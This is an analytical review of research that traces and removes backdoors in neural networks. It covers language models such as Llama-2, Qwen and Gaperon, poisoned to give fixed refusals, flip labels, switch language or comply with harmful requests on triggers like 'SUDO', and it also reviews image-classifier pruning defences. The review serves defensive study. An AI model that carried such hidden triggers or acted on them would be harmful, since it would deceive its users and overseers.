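In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads behind three backdoors in Llama-2-7B (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B (2024). ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists the work among its 2026 papers as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label sports news as world news when lines of old verse surrounded the article. Another made it give a fixed refusal when a prompt began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO".

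They first trained probes, small classifiers that read the activations at the last token of a prompt and predict whether the prompt contains the trigger. From the first layer onwards, the probes were 90% to 100% accurate on new prompts. This shows that the activations contain information about the trigger, but not that the model uses it. The trigger is a visible piece of text, so a probe could probably recognise it in a model without a backdoor too.

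To measure each head's effect, Yu and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the model on triggered prompts and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a clean prompt, but replace the head's output with that average.
3. Measure how much this raises the probability of the attacker's response, y′.

If y′ has L tokens, the head's score on one prompt is

P(y′ | clean prompt, head replaced)^(1/L) − P(y′ | clean prompt)^(1/L).

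The root converts the probability of the whole response into an average per token, and the final score is the mean over many prompts. The score measures the effect of denoising, the reversed patching that Kramár and colleagues describe, rather than the average effect of ablation. It can find heads that can substitute for each other, but may miss heads that have an effect only in combination.

A head can score well without being able to trigger the backdoor by itself. Suppose the attacker's response has ten tokens. On a clean prompt, the model gives the first token a probability of 0.001 and each later token a probability of 1 once the response has started. The geometric mean is 0.001^(1/10), or 0.50. If replacing a head's output raises the first probability to 0.01, the mean rises to 0.63 and the head scores 0.13, although the model would still start the response only about once in 100 attempts.

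Most of the roughly 1,000 heads in each model had scores close to zero. Yu and colleagues then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero on triggered prompts. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Model and backdoor | No ablation | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, wrong label | 100% | 95.16% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.22% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
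| Llama-2, harmful compliance | 75.78% | 11.72% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Qwen2.5, wrong label | 91.94% | 85.48% | 59.68% | 30.65% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.50% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen2.5, harmful compliance | 78.91% | 77.34% | 66.80% | 54.30% |

The claim in the paper's abstract that ablating about 3% of the heads is enough to cut attack success by over 90% holds in only two of the six cases, the wrong label and harmful compliance in Llama-2. For the fixed refusal in Qwen2.5, attack success was higher after ablating 32 heads than after ablating 16. One possible reason is that the scores come from clean prompts, where switching on one head can help to start the backdoor. On a triggered prompt, other heads may have the same effect once that head is gone.

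### A vector that turns the backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues had more success with a direction in the residual stream. They summed the average outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads on triggered inputs to get a backdoor vector, then added it to or subtracted it from the stream at the last token in a single layer.

Subtracting the vector in the best layer reduced attack success to between 0.39% and 4.69% for the three Llama-2 backdoors. In Qwen2.5, attack success fell to zero for the wrong-label backdoor and 25% for the fixed-refusal backdoor, but only to 55.86% for the harmful-compliance backdoor. Adding the vector to clean prompts produced the attacker's output in 26.56% to 100% of cases. Vectors made from random heads had much less effect. Adding them gave at most 6.71% attack success, and subtracting them lowered attack success by about 10 percentage points.

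The comparison with random heads is good evidence that the selected heads carry something specific to the backdoor. The ablations lack this comparison, which would have been just as useful there. However, the vector is an average of the heads' whole output on triggered prompts, so it also includes whatever they contribute on clean prompts. Subtracting only the difference between their triggered and clean averages would be a more precise test.

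### Choosing components together

Scoring heads one at a time can't show which combination to remove. *SafeSeek* instead learns on-off switches for all neurons together. Each neuron has an adjustable number z and is on if sigmoid(z), which lies between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The gradient of a hard switch is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to adjust z. The method therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which computes the output with the hard switch but the gradient with the smooth sigmoid.

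The method learns two sets of switches. One set defines a clean network, which should answer clean prompts as before and answer triggered prompts as if the trigger weren't there. The other defines a backdoor circuit, which should produce the attacker's output on triggered prompts but not the normal answer on clean ones. Training also penalises removals from the clean network, neurons in the backdoor circuit, and overlap between the two. The method needs only about 100 examples, but the defender must know the trigger.

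*SafeSeek* tested this on Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025), and also counted the outputs of the weight matrices inside attention as neurons. A phrase triggered refusal, the letters "cf" triggered harmful compliance, and a poetic style triggered wrong labels. The last column gives results on a dataset that was not used to plant the backdoor.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons ablated | Attack success before | After | After, other dataset |
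|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama-3.1, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

Scores on three tests of general ability fell by at most 3.3 points. Performance sometimes fell further on clean prompts from the dataset that carried the backdoor. In the worst case, ROUGE, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference answer, fell from 92.9 to 82.5.

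When *SafeSeek* ablated whole attention heads instead of neurons, removing 3.61% of them lowered the success rate of Llama-3.1's refusal backdoor from 100% to 6.6%. Yu and colleagues had ablated a similar share of heads in Llama-2, but a similar backdoor still succeeded 69.53% of the time. The models and triggers differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that choosing heads jointly, as *SafeSeek* does, is worth the effort.

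The paper describes the backdoor circuit as separate from the model's ordinary abilities, but its figures only partly support this. For the refusal backdoor, the circuit that reproduces the attack by itself contains about 1.7% of Llama-3.1's neurons and 6.8% of Qwen3's. Its overlap with the clean network is 1.70% and 6.75%, respectively. If these are all shares of the same total, the overlap is a small part of the whole network but includes nearly every neuron in the backdoor circuit. In Llama-3.1, most of the neurons whose removal disabled the backdoor would then lie outside the circuit that could reproduce it.

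### When low attack success isn't a repair

Attack success does not measure what the model does when the attack fails. For the fixed refusal, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." A model that answered every triggered prompt with "Sorry, that isn't something I can do" would score zero but be just as useless. The 69.53% attack success that remained in Llama-2 after head ablation is therefore a minimum for how often the model still refused, as are the much lower figures for the backdoor vector.

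Other definitions of a successful attack miss different problems. In the news task, any answer other than "World" counts as a failed attack, even nonsense. For harmful compliance, the attack succeeds if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Nonsense would then count as a successful attack, and a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would appear fully repaired.

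*SafeSeek* reports a false repair, in which an ablation removed a backdoor by destroying the model. In a version of the method without the straight-through estimator, ablating 0.10% of the neurons reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate to zero on both datasets, the best result in the comparison by that measure. But accuracy on school maths problems also fell from 72.5% to zero, and accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option questions, fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, about what guessing would achieve.

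Image researchers use robust accuracy to catch this kind of failure. The equivalent for text is to check whether the model answers triggered prompts normally again and still answers clean prompts normally. In the successful version of the same experiment, ROUGE on triggered prompts rose from 2.9 to 52.7, compared with 72.1 on clean prompts. These scores are much better evidence of a repair than attack success alone. Yu and colleagues report neither measure for their ablations, so their results show that the attacker's output became less common, but not that the models worked properly again.

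### A trigger that uses the model's own French

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pre-training. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. Several studies from the same laboratory have since tried to trace how these backdoors work.

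In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the trigger uses the same attention heads as ordinary French or German. They identified the trigger heads by comparing real triggers with fake Latin phrases of the same length and patching one head at a time. They identified the language heads by comparing English text with French or German text, all without triggers. They then measured the overlap between the ten highest-ranked heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

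The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across model sizes and languages, so three to six of the ten heads were the same. Chance alone would give an index below 0.01. The models also used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish text, although neither language has a trigger, so it is unlikely that the heads came to handle language only because of the backdoor.

Shared heads are awkward to remove, like the hybrid filters in image classifiers. When Lasnier and colleagues ablated the heads common to both lists, the models became worse at predicting German after both the trigger and ordinary German text. Disabling the German backdoor this way would also impair the model's normal German. For French, the ablation had almost no effect in either setting in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues think that extensive training on French gave these models other routes to the same output. If so,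 a French backdoor could still work after a defender ablated these heads.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8B model. They replaced the trigger's tokens with noise, which made the output revert to English, and then restored one part of the original activations at a time. The recovery score is

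(L_patched − L_noise) / (L_trigger − L_noise),

where L is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English ones. A score of 100% means that restoring the part brings back the trigger's full effect.

Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the three trigger words into a signal at the trigger's last token. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for only 20% to 25%, so ablating a few highly ranked heads could leave most of the signal in place. The trigger succeeded at least 96% of the time in five of the six word orders, and 69.8% of the time when the words were fully reversed.

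The signal then stays at that last token until the final layer, where the MLP accounts for about 62% of the effect on the French logits. The signal is hard to recognise as French in the layers between. Probes that Kulumba and colleagues trained on ordinary French and English text classified triggered prompts as English in layers 17 to 26. By contrast, the probes that easily found triggers in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 were trained on triggered examples, which a defender may not have.

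Kulumba and colleagues take the probes' failure as evidence that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to natural French. This inference is less certain than their account of the rest of the circuit, because they also found no stable direction for natural French in those layers.

Replacing the activations at the last trigger token, in any layer, removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect. But those activations also carry information the model needs to continue the text, and replacing them sometimes made the output nonsensical. Kulumba and colleagues noticed this when they read the outputs but did not measure how often it happened.

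Their noise caused some of the same spoofing as zero ablation and produced garbled text in six of the ten cases they examined. When they replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, most of the main results hardly changed. The exception was layer 3, where restoring the last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words. Noise in the other trigger tokens had apparently prevented later heads from completing the signal.

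### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Replacing everything at one token is a crude way to remove a single signal. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for something more precise in the 1B and 8B Gaperon models by training separate sparse autoencoders on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream.

To find features that respond to the trigger, they compared three sets of prompts:

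- English text followed by the trigger;
- ordinary requests to translate English text into French or German;
- random samples of the models' training mixture, with the trigger removed.

The translation requests help to rule out features that are active whenever the model is about to write French. For each feature, precision is the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts, and recall is the share of triggered prompts that activate it. The F1 score combines the two:

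F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

This test is demanding because there were 5,000 triggered prompts and roughly 100 million tokens of ordinary text. A feature that responded to every triggered prompt, but also to one ordinary token in 20,000, would have a precision of only 50%.

Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features with the highest F1 scores affected the output. In one test, they ablated up to ten of these features on triggered prompts. In the other, they steered the model by adding one feature's direction to the activations on clean prompts. Each test used 100 prompts and a program that identifies the language of the continuation.

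An autoencoder only approximates the original activations, and the approximation can break the backdoor even when no feature is ablated. At layer 15, two of the four residual-stream autoencoders reduced the French trigger's success to zero before any ablation. Antoun and colleagues excluded such cases by requiring at least half of the triggered prompts to switch language before the ablation.

The clearest results come from layer 15 of the 8B model. The table shows one of the best-detecting autoencoders for each type of activation.

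| Language and type of activation | Best F1 | Language switch before ablation | After ablation | Switch on clean prompts with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French, MLP | 1.000 | 100% | 98% | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German, MLP | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

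Features of all three types detected the trigger almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much effect on the output. After the residual-stream ablations, 89% of continuations for the French trigger and 97% for the German trigger were in English, so the model was still producing recognisable language. These percentages don't show whether the text was good or whether the model could still write French when it should. But a feature that almost never responds to ordinary text seems safer to remove than a shared attention head.

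The difference arises because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. By layer 15, the heads in layers 3 to 7 have already written the trigger signal into the stream. Suppose the signal's strength is 8, and an attention head in layer 15 responds to the trigger by adding 0.5. A feature of that layer's attention output would then be active on every triggered prompt and no others, for an F1 score of 1, but ablating it would leave the signal at 8. A residual-stream feature can capture the accumulated signal, and ablating that feature would remove most of it.

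Attention and MLP features may still be able to control a backdoor. In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues compared the three feature types only at layers 15 and 26. Attention features in the layers that assemble the signal, or MLP features in the final layer that converts it into French, might have more influence.

The steering test may also understate how much control the best detectors have. Antoun and colleagues set the steering strength as a multiple of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts. For a feature that responds only to the trigger, that activation would be close to zero, so steering would add almost nothing. The ablation results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that most of the attention and MLP features had little control.

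Steering may have failed for German because the same layer-15 feature was the best detector for both triggers. A feature that responds to either phrase can be necessary for the switch, but it can't by itself determine which language comes next. Antoun and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%. But in another of their experiments, with an autoencoder trained on data without the triggers, steering one feature made 93% of clean prompts continue in German, so the model can evidently write German when steered the right way.

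### High gradients in the last layer

Ablating and steering many features takes a lot of computation, so Antoun and colleagues also tried gradient times activation, the estimate behind attribution patching. For V, they used the sum of the logits of a set of French words minus the sum for a set of English ones. They called a feature a driver if it was among the 20 with the largest estimates on at least half of the triggered prompts. For the French trigger, 105 of the 130 candidate features in the two models were drivers, so the label did little to narrow the search.

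The estimate can mislead, as it did in the last layer of the 8B model. Three candidate features in that layer were among the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but steering with any of them produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts. Ablating all three changed the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 71% to 77%. If these features controlled the backdoor, the share would probably have fallen.

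These features seem to be part of the readout, the stage where the model turns a choice of language into particular words. The best detector among them responded to 95% of triggered prompts, but its precision was only 19%, and it mostly made common French words more likely. Any feature that directly raises French logits has a large gradient here, even if it is unrelated to the trigger. Suppose French leads by 5 points because ten features contribute 0.5 each. All ten would get high estimates, but ablating three would still leave French ahead by 3.5.

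### Autoencoders that never saw the trigger

The strong layer-15 results also depended on the autoencoder's training data, to which Antoun and colleagues had added triggered examples until they made up about 1% of the total. When the autoencoder was trained on the models' ordinary training mixture, with about 0.02% triggered examples, ablation at the same layer lowered the rate of switching by at most 38 points for French and 5 points for German.

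With no triggered examples, the best F1 scores at layer 15 were 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and steering worked for both languages. However, the autoencoders with the best steering results also disrupted the triggers before ablation, leaving only 16% of the French switches and none of the German ones. At layer 26, the best French F1 score was only 0.17, but ablation lowered the French trigger's success rate from 75% to 39% and the German trigger's from 92% to 39%.

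Antoun and colleagues intended this to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. The approximation is only partial, because they used triggered prompts to choose which features to test.

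## Searching for backdoor neurons with clean data only

Someone who downloads a suspicious image classifier may have only the network and a few hundred clean images. Neurons that are inactive on clean images may belong to a backdoor or simply be dead, and measuring their influence on clean accuracy can't show which. Researchers have therefore looked for other properties that backdoor neurons should have and that a defender can measure without the trigger. They test each idea on backdoors they planted themselves, so they can compare the resulting ranking of neurons with one that uses the trigger.

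### Trigger-activated change

The usual yardstick is trigger-activated change (TAC), the average difference in a neuron's activation between the same inputs with and without the trigger. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, define it for a channel, which is the output of one convolutional filter:

TAC(k) = average over images x of ‖Fₖ(x′) − Fₖ(x)‖,

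where x′ is the image x with the trigger added, and Fₖ(x) is the grid of numbers that channel k outputs. The bars stand for the length of the difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Two passes per image are enough to score every channel in the network, but a defender who doesn't have the trigger can't make the second pass.

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana et al., 2025) averages the signed difference instead. If the trigger raises a neuron's output by 3 on half of the images and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the first version of TAC is 3 and the signed version is 0.

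A large TAC means that a neuron responds to the trigger, but the attack may not depend on that neuron. For example, if the yellow square covers part of a stop sign's lettering, the outputs of neurons that detect lettering will also change. TAC also depends on the scale of a neuron's output. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 raises its TAC tenfold without changing the function the network computes or the effect of zeroing the neuron.

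In the last hidden layer, just before the output, there is a simple link between TAC and the attack. Let w_pi be the weight from neuron i to the attacker's class p, and w_ji its weight to another class j. On average, the trigger raises p's lead over j by

Σᵢ (w_pi − w_ji) · TAC(i),

using the signed version. A neuron with a TAC of 5 and a weight difference of 0.1 adds 0.5 to the lead, while a neuron with a TAC of 1 and a weight difference of 2 adds 2. Earlier layers have no such formula. There, a more direct test is to ablate filters on triggered inputs, as Li and colleagues did when they found hybrid filters.

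### Low activity on clean inputs

Fine-Pruning (Liu et al., 2018) assumes that backdoor neurons respond to the trigger and little else. It ranks neurons by their average activation on clean data and prunes (permanently ablates) the least active ones. The defender then fine-tunes the network on clean data to recover lost accuracy.

Researchers still use the method as a baseline. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to one module of models that process both images and text. The paper prunes the largest share of neurons, between 10% and 95%, whose removal lowers performance on clean inputs by no more than 2.5%, then fine-tunes on 1,000 clean samples.

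Dead neurons and hybrid filters both limit this ranking, and published results vary widely. Fine-Pruning left a patch-trigger attack on CIFAR-10 with a success rate of 5% in tests by Wu and Wang, 3% in tests by Zheng and colleagues, and 100% in tests by Iwahana and colleagues, though the patches and settings differed between the three. Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons, whereas in the original experiments Liu and colleagues had to remove most of the filters before the attack's success rate fell sharply.

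The effect of pruning is also hard to separate from that of fine-tuning. In Zheng and colleagues' test with the patch, fine-tuning alone did slightly better than the full method of pruning and fine-tuning, leaving attack success at 2%. Against a picture blended faintly into the whole image, attack success was 70% after fine-tuning alone and 3% after the full method. In Wu and Wang's results for a blended trigger, however, fine-tuning alone did better, leaving attack success at 10% or 47%, depending on the learning rate, compared with 65% after the full method.

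### Sensitivity calculated from the weights

A trigger is often a small change to an image that has a large effect on the output, so some part of the network must amplify it. Zheng and colleagues look for the channels that could amplify a change most, as measured by the Lipschitz constant. This is the largest possible change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. For a neuron with weights 3 and 4, the constant is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so moving the inputs by a distance of 1 changes the neuron's weighted sum, w·x + b, by at most 5.

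From the image to channel k in layer l, the constant is at most

‖wₖ‖ · σ₁ · σ₂ ⋯ σ₍ₗ₋₁₎,

where ‖wₖ‖ is the most that the channel's own weights can stretch an input, and each σ is the equivalent for an earlier layer. Channels in the same layer share all the σ terms, so comparing them only requires their own weights. Channel Lipschitzness pruning, or CLP, removes every channel whose value lies more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10. CLP needs no data, and it took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

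In a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, this bound correlated strongly with TAC. Although CLP never runs the network, it lowered average attack success from 98.7% to 2.8% across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, while clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%.

However, the bound is a worst case that realistic images may never come close to, and ordinary filters can also have large weights. The cut-off can also fail when several channels stand out together. Suppose seven of a layer's 64 channels are backdoor channels that share one high value, and the other 57 share one low value. The seven lie √(57/7), or 2.85, standard deviations above the average, so a cut-off of 3 prunes none of them. With only six backdoor channels, each would lie 3.11 standard deviations above the average, and CLP would prune them all.

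The best cut-off varies as well. Zheng and colleagues found that 3 to 4 was generally a good choice, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9, which didn't work for other architectures. Iwahana and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and got much worse results than Zheng and colleagues had. Against an attack that warps the image, CLP left their ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 10% and an attack success rate of 100%, presumably because the damaged network assigned every image to the attacker's class. Zheng and colleagues had reported 94% and 0.6% for the same type of attack.

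Li and colleagues also use the size of the weights, but take clean accuracy into account. They give each filter a mask mₖ between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and choose the masks that minimise

clean loss + λ Σ mₖ‖wₖ‖.

The penalty encourages removing filters with large weights unless the clean task needs them. Most of the backdoor filters they examined had larger weights than clean filters whose removal affected the clean loss equally, so the penalty should mainly target backdoor filters. But they also found that some advanced attacks may produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to distinguish from redundant filters.

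### Noise in the weights

Fine-Pruning uses ordinary activations on clean data, and CLP uses only the network's weights. Other methods alter the network or its activations to produce activity that clean inputs alone would not.

Wu and Wang's search for damaging weight changes showed that a backdoored network can start giving the attacker's label without the trigger. Adversarial Neuron Pruning, or ANP, uses this search to score individual neurons. Each neuron has a mask m, which multiplies its incoming weights w but leaves its bias b alone. ANP chooses the masks that minimise

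α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b),

where L is the loss on clean images, α sets the balance between the two terms, and the maximum is over all δ and ξ between −ε and ε. The first term keeps the masked network accurate, and the second makes it resistant to the most damaging noise. A neuron that does harm when perturbed, but contributes little otherwise, should end up with a low mask. ANP prunes the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold, and doesn't fine-tune afterwards.

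In the earlier example, an inactive neuron has weighted inputs that add up to 3 and a bias of −5. With a mask of 1 and ε = 0.4, the strongest noise gives 3 × 1.4 − 5 × 0.6 = 1.2, so the neuron becomes active. With a mask of 0.6, the result is 3 × 1.0 − 5 × 0.6 = 0, and the neuron stays off. Lowering the mask further wouldn't reduce the loss, so the mask may stop near 0.6 even if the neuron belongs to the backdoor. Pruning with a threshold of 0.7 would remove this neuron, but a threshold of 0.2 would leave it in the network.

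Batch normalisation could cancel the noise by rescaling signals between layers, so in networks that use it, Wu and Wang perturb its scale and shift instead of the weights and bias. They tested ANP with 500 clean images on a ResNet-18, which has 4,810 neurons by their count. After pruning, attack success was between 0.3% and 4.0% for six attacks, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points.

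Later tests of ANP have been less favourable. Zheng and colleagues note that it needs careful tuning for different attacks. When Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, attack success stayed above 90% for three of their six attacks. Li, Lyu and colleagues report in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023) that ANP fails on attacks in which the attacker manipulates training to shape the network's internal features. They suspect that the backdoor neurons are too intertwined with ordinary features for noise to expose them.

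### Unlearning the clean task

Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, or RNP, damages the network deliberately and then partly repairs it:

1. Train all the weights to increase the loss on clean images, until clean accuracy is close to chance. This is called unlearning.
2. Freeze the new weights and give each filter a mask, which starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Adjust only the masks to reduce the loss on the same images.
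3. Prune the filters with low masks from the original network.

Unlearning on clean images should mainly damage what the network uses to classify them, and leave most of the backdoor intact. Li, Lyu and colleagues found that the unlearned network tends to give every clean image the attacker's label, which reveals the target class. If the second step could change every weight, it would undo the unlearning. It adjusts only one mask per filter, which can turn filters down but not up, so it has to work by turning down the ones that now do harm.

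Li, Lyu and colleagues think a low mask indicates that the network has repurposed a filter's backdoor neurons to replace lost clean features. But it isn't obvious why the repair would turn down a filter it was reusing. A simpler explanation is that the unlearned network's errors are mostly predictions of the attacker's class, so turning down the filters that favour this class quickly reduces the loss. If the errors were mostly predictions of an ordinary class instead, the masks would probably be low for that class's filters.

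In one network with a patch backdoor, pruning 41 neurons lowered attack success from 100% to 0.20%. RNP did better than ANP against nine of the 12 attacks that Li, Lyu and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10.

Lin and colleagues, who had found that clean and triggered unlearning change many of the same neurons, skip the repair. They score each neuron by how much clean unlearning changes its weights:

NWC(k) = Σᵢ |weight i after unlearning − weight i before|.

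Lin and colleagues suggest that neuron weight change (NWC) works because backdoor neurons can reach high activations, which makes them easy to change through unlearning. When unlearning raises those activations further, they outweigh the signals that support the correct label. In the last convolutional layer of their backdoored network, the highest average activation was 1.71, compared with 0.57 in a clean network.

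NWC can miss a backdoor neuron that stays silent on clean images throughout unlearning, because the neuron's weights don't change and its NWC is 0. Fine-Pruning would remove that neuron first, while a ranking by NWC would put it last. NWC can find a neuron that starts out silent only if changes in earlier layers activate it during unlearning.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that neurons with a high NWC may also support clean accuracy, so they set only the most-changed weights in the top-ranked neurons to zero. They then fine-tune with a penalty on large gradients to keep the backdoor from returning. When Iwahana and colleagues tested the method, average attack success was still 47% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on GTSRB, a set of German road signs in 43 classes. However, they did not test the complete method, because fine-tuning with the penalty had greatly reduced accuracy and they used ordinary fine-tuning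 instead.

### The smallest shift towards one class

Iwahana and colleagues' own method starts with the trigger's likely effect on the last hidden layer. Let x̂ᵢ be that layer's activations on clean image i, and let wₖ be the weights from the layer to class k. For each class k, the method finds the shortest single shift s that would send every clean image to k:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

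Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j on image i after the shift. (The formula leaves out the output layer's biases.) The problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve reliably. Each class j needs only one constraint, for the image on which k trails j by the most. With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, this reduces the constraints from 22,500 to nine.

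Suppose there are only two classes, j and k, wₖ − wⱼ is (3, 4), and class k trails class j by 10 points on the hardest image. The shortest shift that closes the gap is (1.2, 1.6), because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10, and its length is 2. If k trailed by 30 points, the shift would be three times as long.

With more classes, s is a sum of the vectors wₖ − wⱼ, each multiplied by a non-negative number. A neuron's entry in s is therefore large if its outgoing weights make it efficient at pushing images towards k. This entry matches the neuron's TAC only if the trigger also works through efficient neurons. Iwahana and colleagues argue that the trigger should do so because attackers keep triggers small, and they found a strong correlation between s and TAC in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

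The length of s can also reveal the attacker's class. Backdoor training tends to move that class's boundary closer to the clean images, so a shorter shift is enough to cross it. Neural Cleanse uses similar reasoning when it searches for the smallest pattern of pixels. Here, the defender computes

zₖ = (‖sₖ‖ − average length) / standard deviation of the lengths

for every class, and flags a class whose z is below a threshold. The table gives results for one clean network and six backdoored ones on each dataset. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

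| Dataset | Threshold | Lowest z, clean network | Attacker's class, backdoored networks | Next-lowest class, backdoored networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −2.0 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −0.14 to −0.55 |
| GTSRB | −2.0 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −1.25 to −1.52 |
| TinyImageNet | −3.5 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −1.94 to −2.61 |

The method identified the right class in all 18 backdoored networks. But it needs different thresholds for different datasets, and a defender may have no backdoored networks to use in choosing them. A threshold of −2.0 would have flagged the clean TinyImageNet network.

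It may also miss an attack with two target classes. If two of CIFAR-10's ten classes had equally short shifts, neither z could be lower than −2.0, so the method would flag neither. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several target classes for future work.

The last step is to fine-tune the network by minimising

L(x, y) + β · L(x with its last-layer activations shifted by s, y)

over clean images x with correct labels y, where s is now the shift for the attacker's class. The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second trains the network to give the correct label in spite of the shift, which should protect it from a trigger that has a similar effect.

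### Overlap with the TAC ranking

Iwahana and colleagues also compared how well the methods find backdoor neurons. They took the top K% of neurons in the last hidden layer by TAC and measured how many were also in each method's top K%. The top K% of a random ranking would contain K% of them on average. Among the earlier methods, RNP was relatively stable, with high overlap at small K on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but low overlap on TinyImageNet. The latent shift s had high overlap at small K on all three datasets.

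This comparison favours the latent-shift method because it covers only the layer in which that method works. Other methods can prune neurons throughout the network, but the comparison doesn't count the backdoor neurons they find in earlier layers.

A separate test measured how well each method removes backdoors. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, averaged over six attacks on a ResNet-18.

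| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.73%, 99.71% | 94.23%, 98.95% | 62.16%, 99.82% |
| Fine-Pruning | 93.48%, 19.57% | 94.83%, 65.36% | 58.45%, 33.35% |
| CLP | 75.73%, 29.33% | 80.75%, 51.96% | 52.56%, 1.84% |
| ANP | 89.88%, 49.34% | 84.20%, 59.39% | 36.88%, 80.92% |
| RNP | 93.56%, 62.65% | 87.60%, 14.45% | 53.77%, 11.24% |
| Latent shift, pruning only | 90.69%, 46.02% | 93.91%, 34.95% | 58.41%, 16.84% |
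| Latent shift, fine-tuning with s | 92.24%, 2.43% | 93.94%, 2.39% | 58.88%, 0.41% |

Overlap with the TAC ranking was a poor predictor of backdoor removal. RNP matched the ranking well on CIFAR-10 but left average attack success at 62.65%. On TinyImageNet, it matched the ranking poorly but left average attack success at only 11.24%.

The amount of pruning may explain part of this. RNP reduced clean accuracy by only 0.17 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.39 points on TinyImageNet, which suggests that it pruned very little on CIFAR-10. Li, Lyu and colleagues normally prune as much as they can before the loss of clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, whereas Iwahana and colleagues used one fixed threshold per dataset. The CIFAR-10 average also combines very different results. RNP lowered attack success to 7% and 1% for two attacks, but left it between 88% and 100% for the other four. On TinyImageNet,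 RNP may have found important filters in earlier layers, which the overlap measure does not cover.

The latent shift had high overlap on every dataset, yet pruning the neurons it ranked highest often left a working backdoor. Evidently, the remaining neurons could still carry enough of the trigger signal. Ordinary fine-tuning after pruning sometimes raised the attack success rate. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, pruning lowered it from 100% to 38%, and fine-tuning on clean images brought it back to 100%.

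Fine-tuning with the shift worked much better, but this defence doesn't select individual neurons. Knowing the attacker's class wasn't essential. When Iwahana and colleagues used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each training step, average attack success was still below 5% on all three datasets, although clean accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The amount of clean data mattered more on GTSRB, where using 1% of the training data instead of 5% still removed the backdoors but reduced average clean accuracy to 70%.

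FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method that makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights, doesn't look for backdoor neurons. On CIFAR-10 it left average attack success at 2.02% and clean accuracy at 92.86%, both slightly better than fine-tuning with the shift, but on GTSRB it left attack success at 34.09%. A defender who only wants to disable a backdoor may not need to find its neurons. No single result in these tests shows that the neurons a method ranked highest were responsible for the backdoor.

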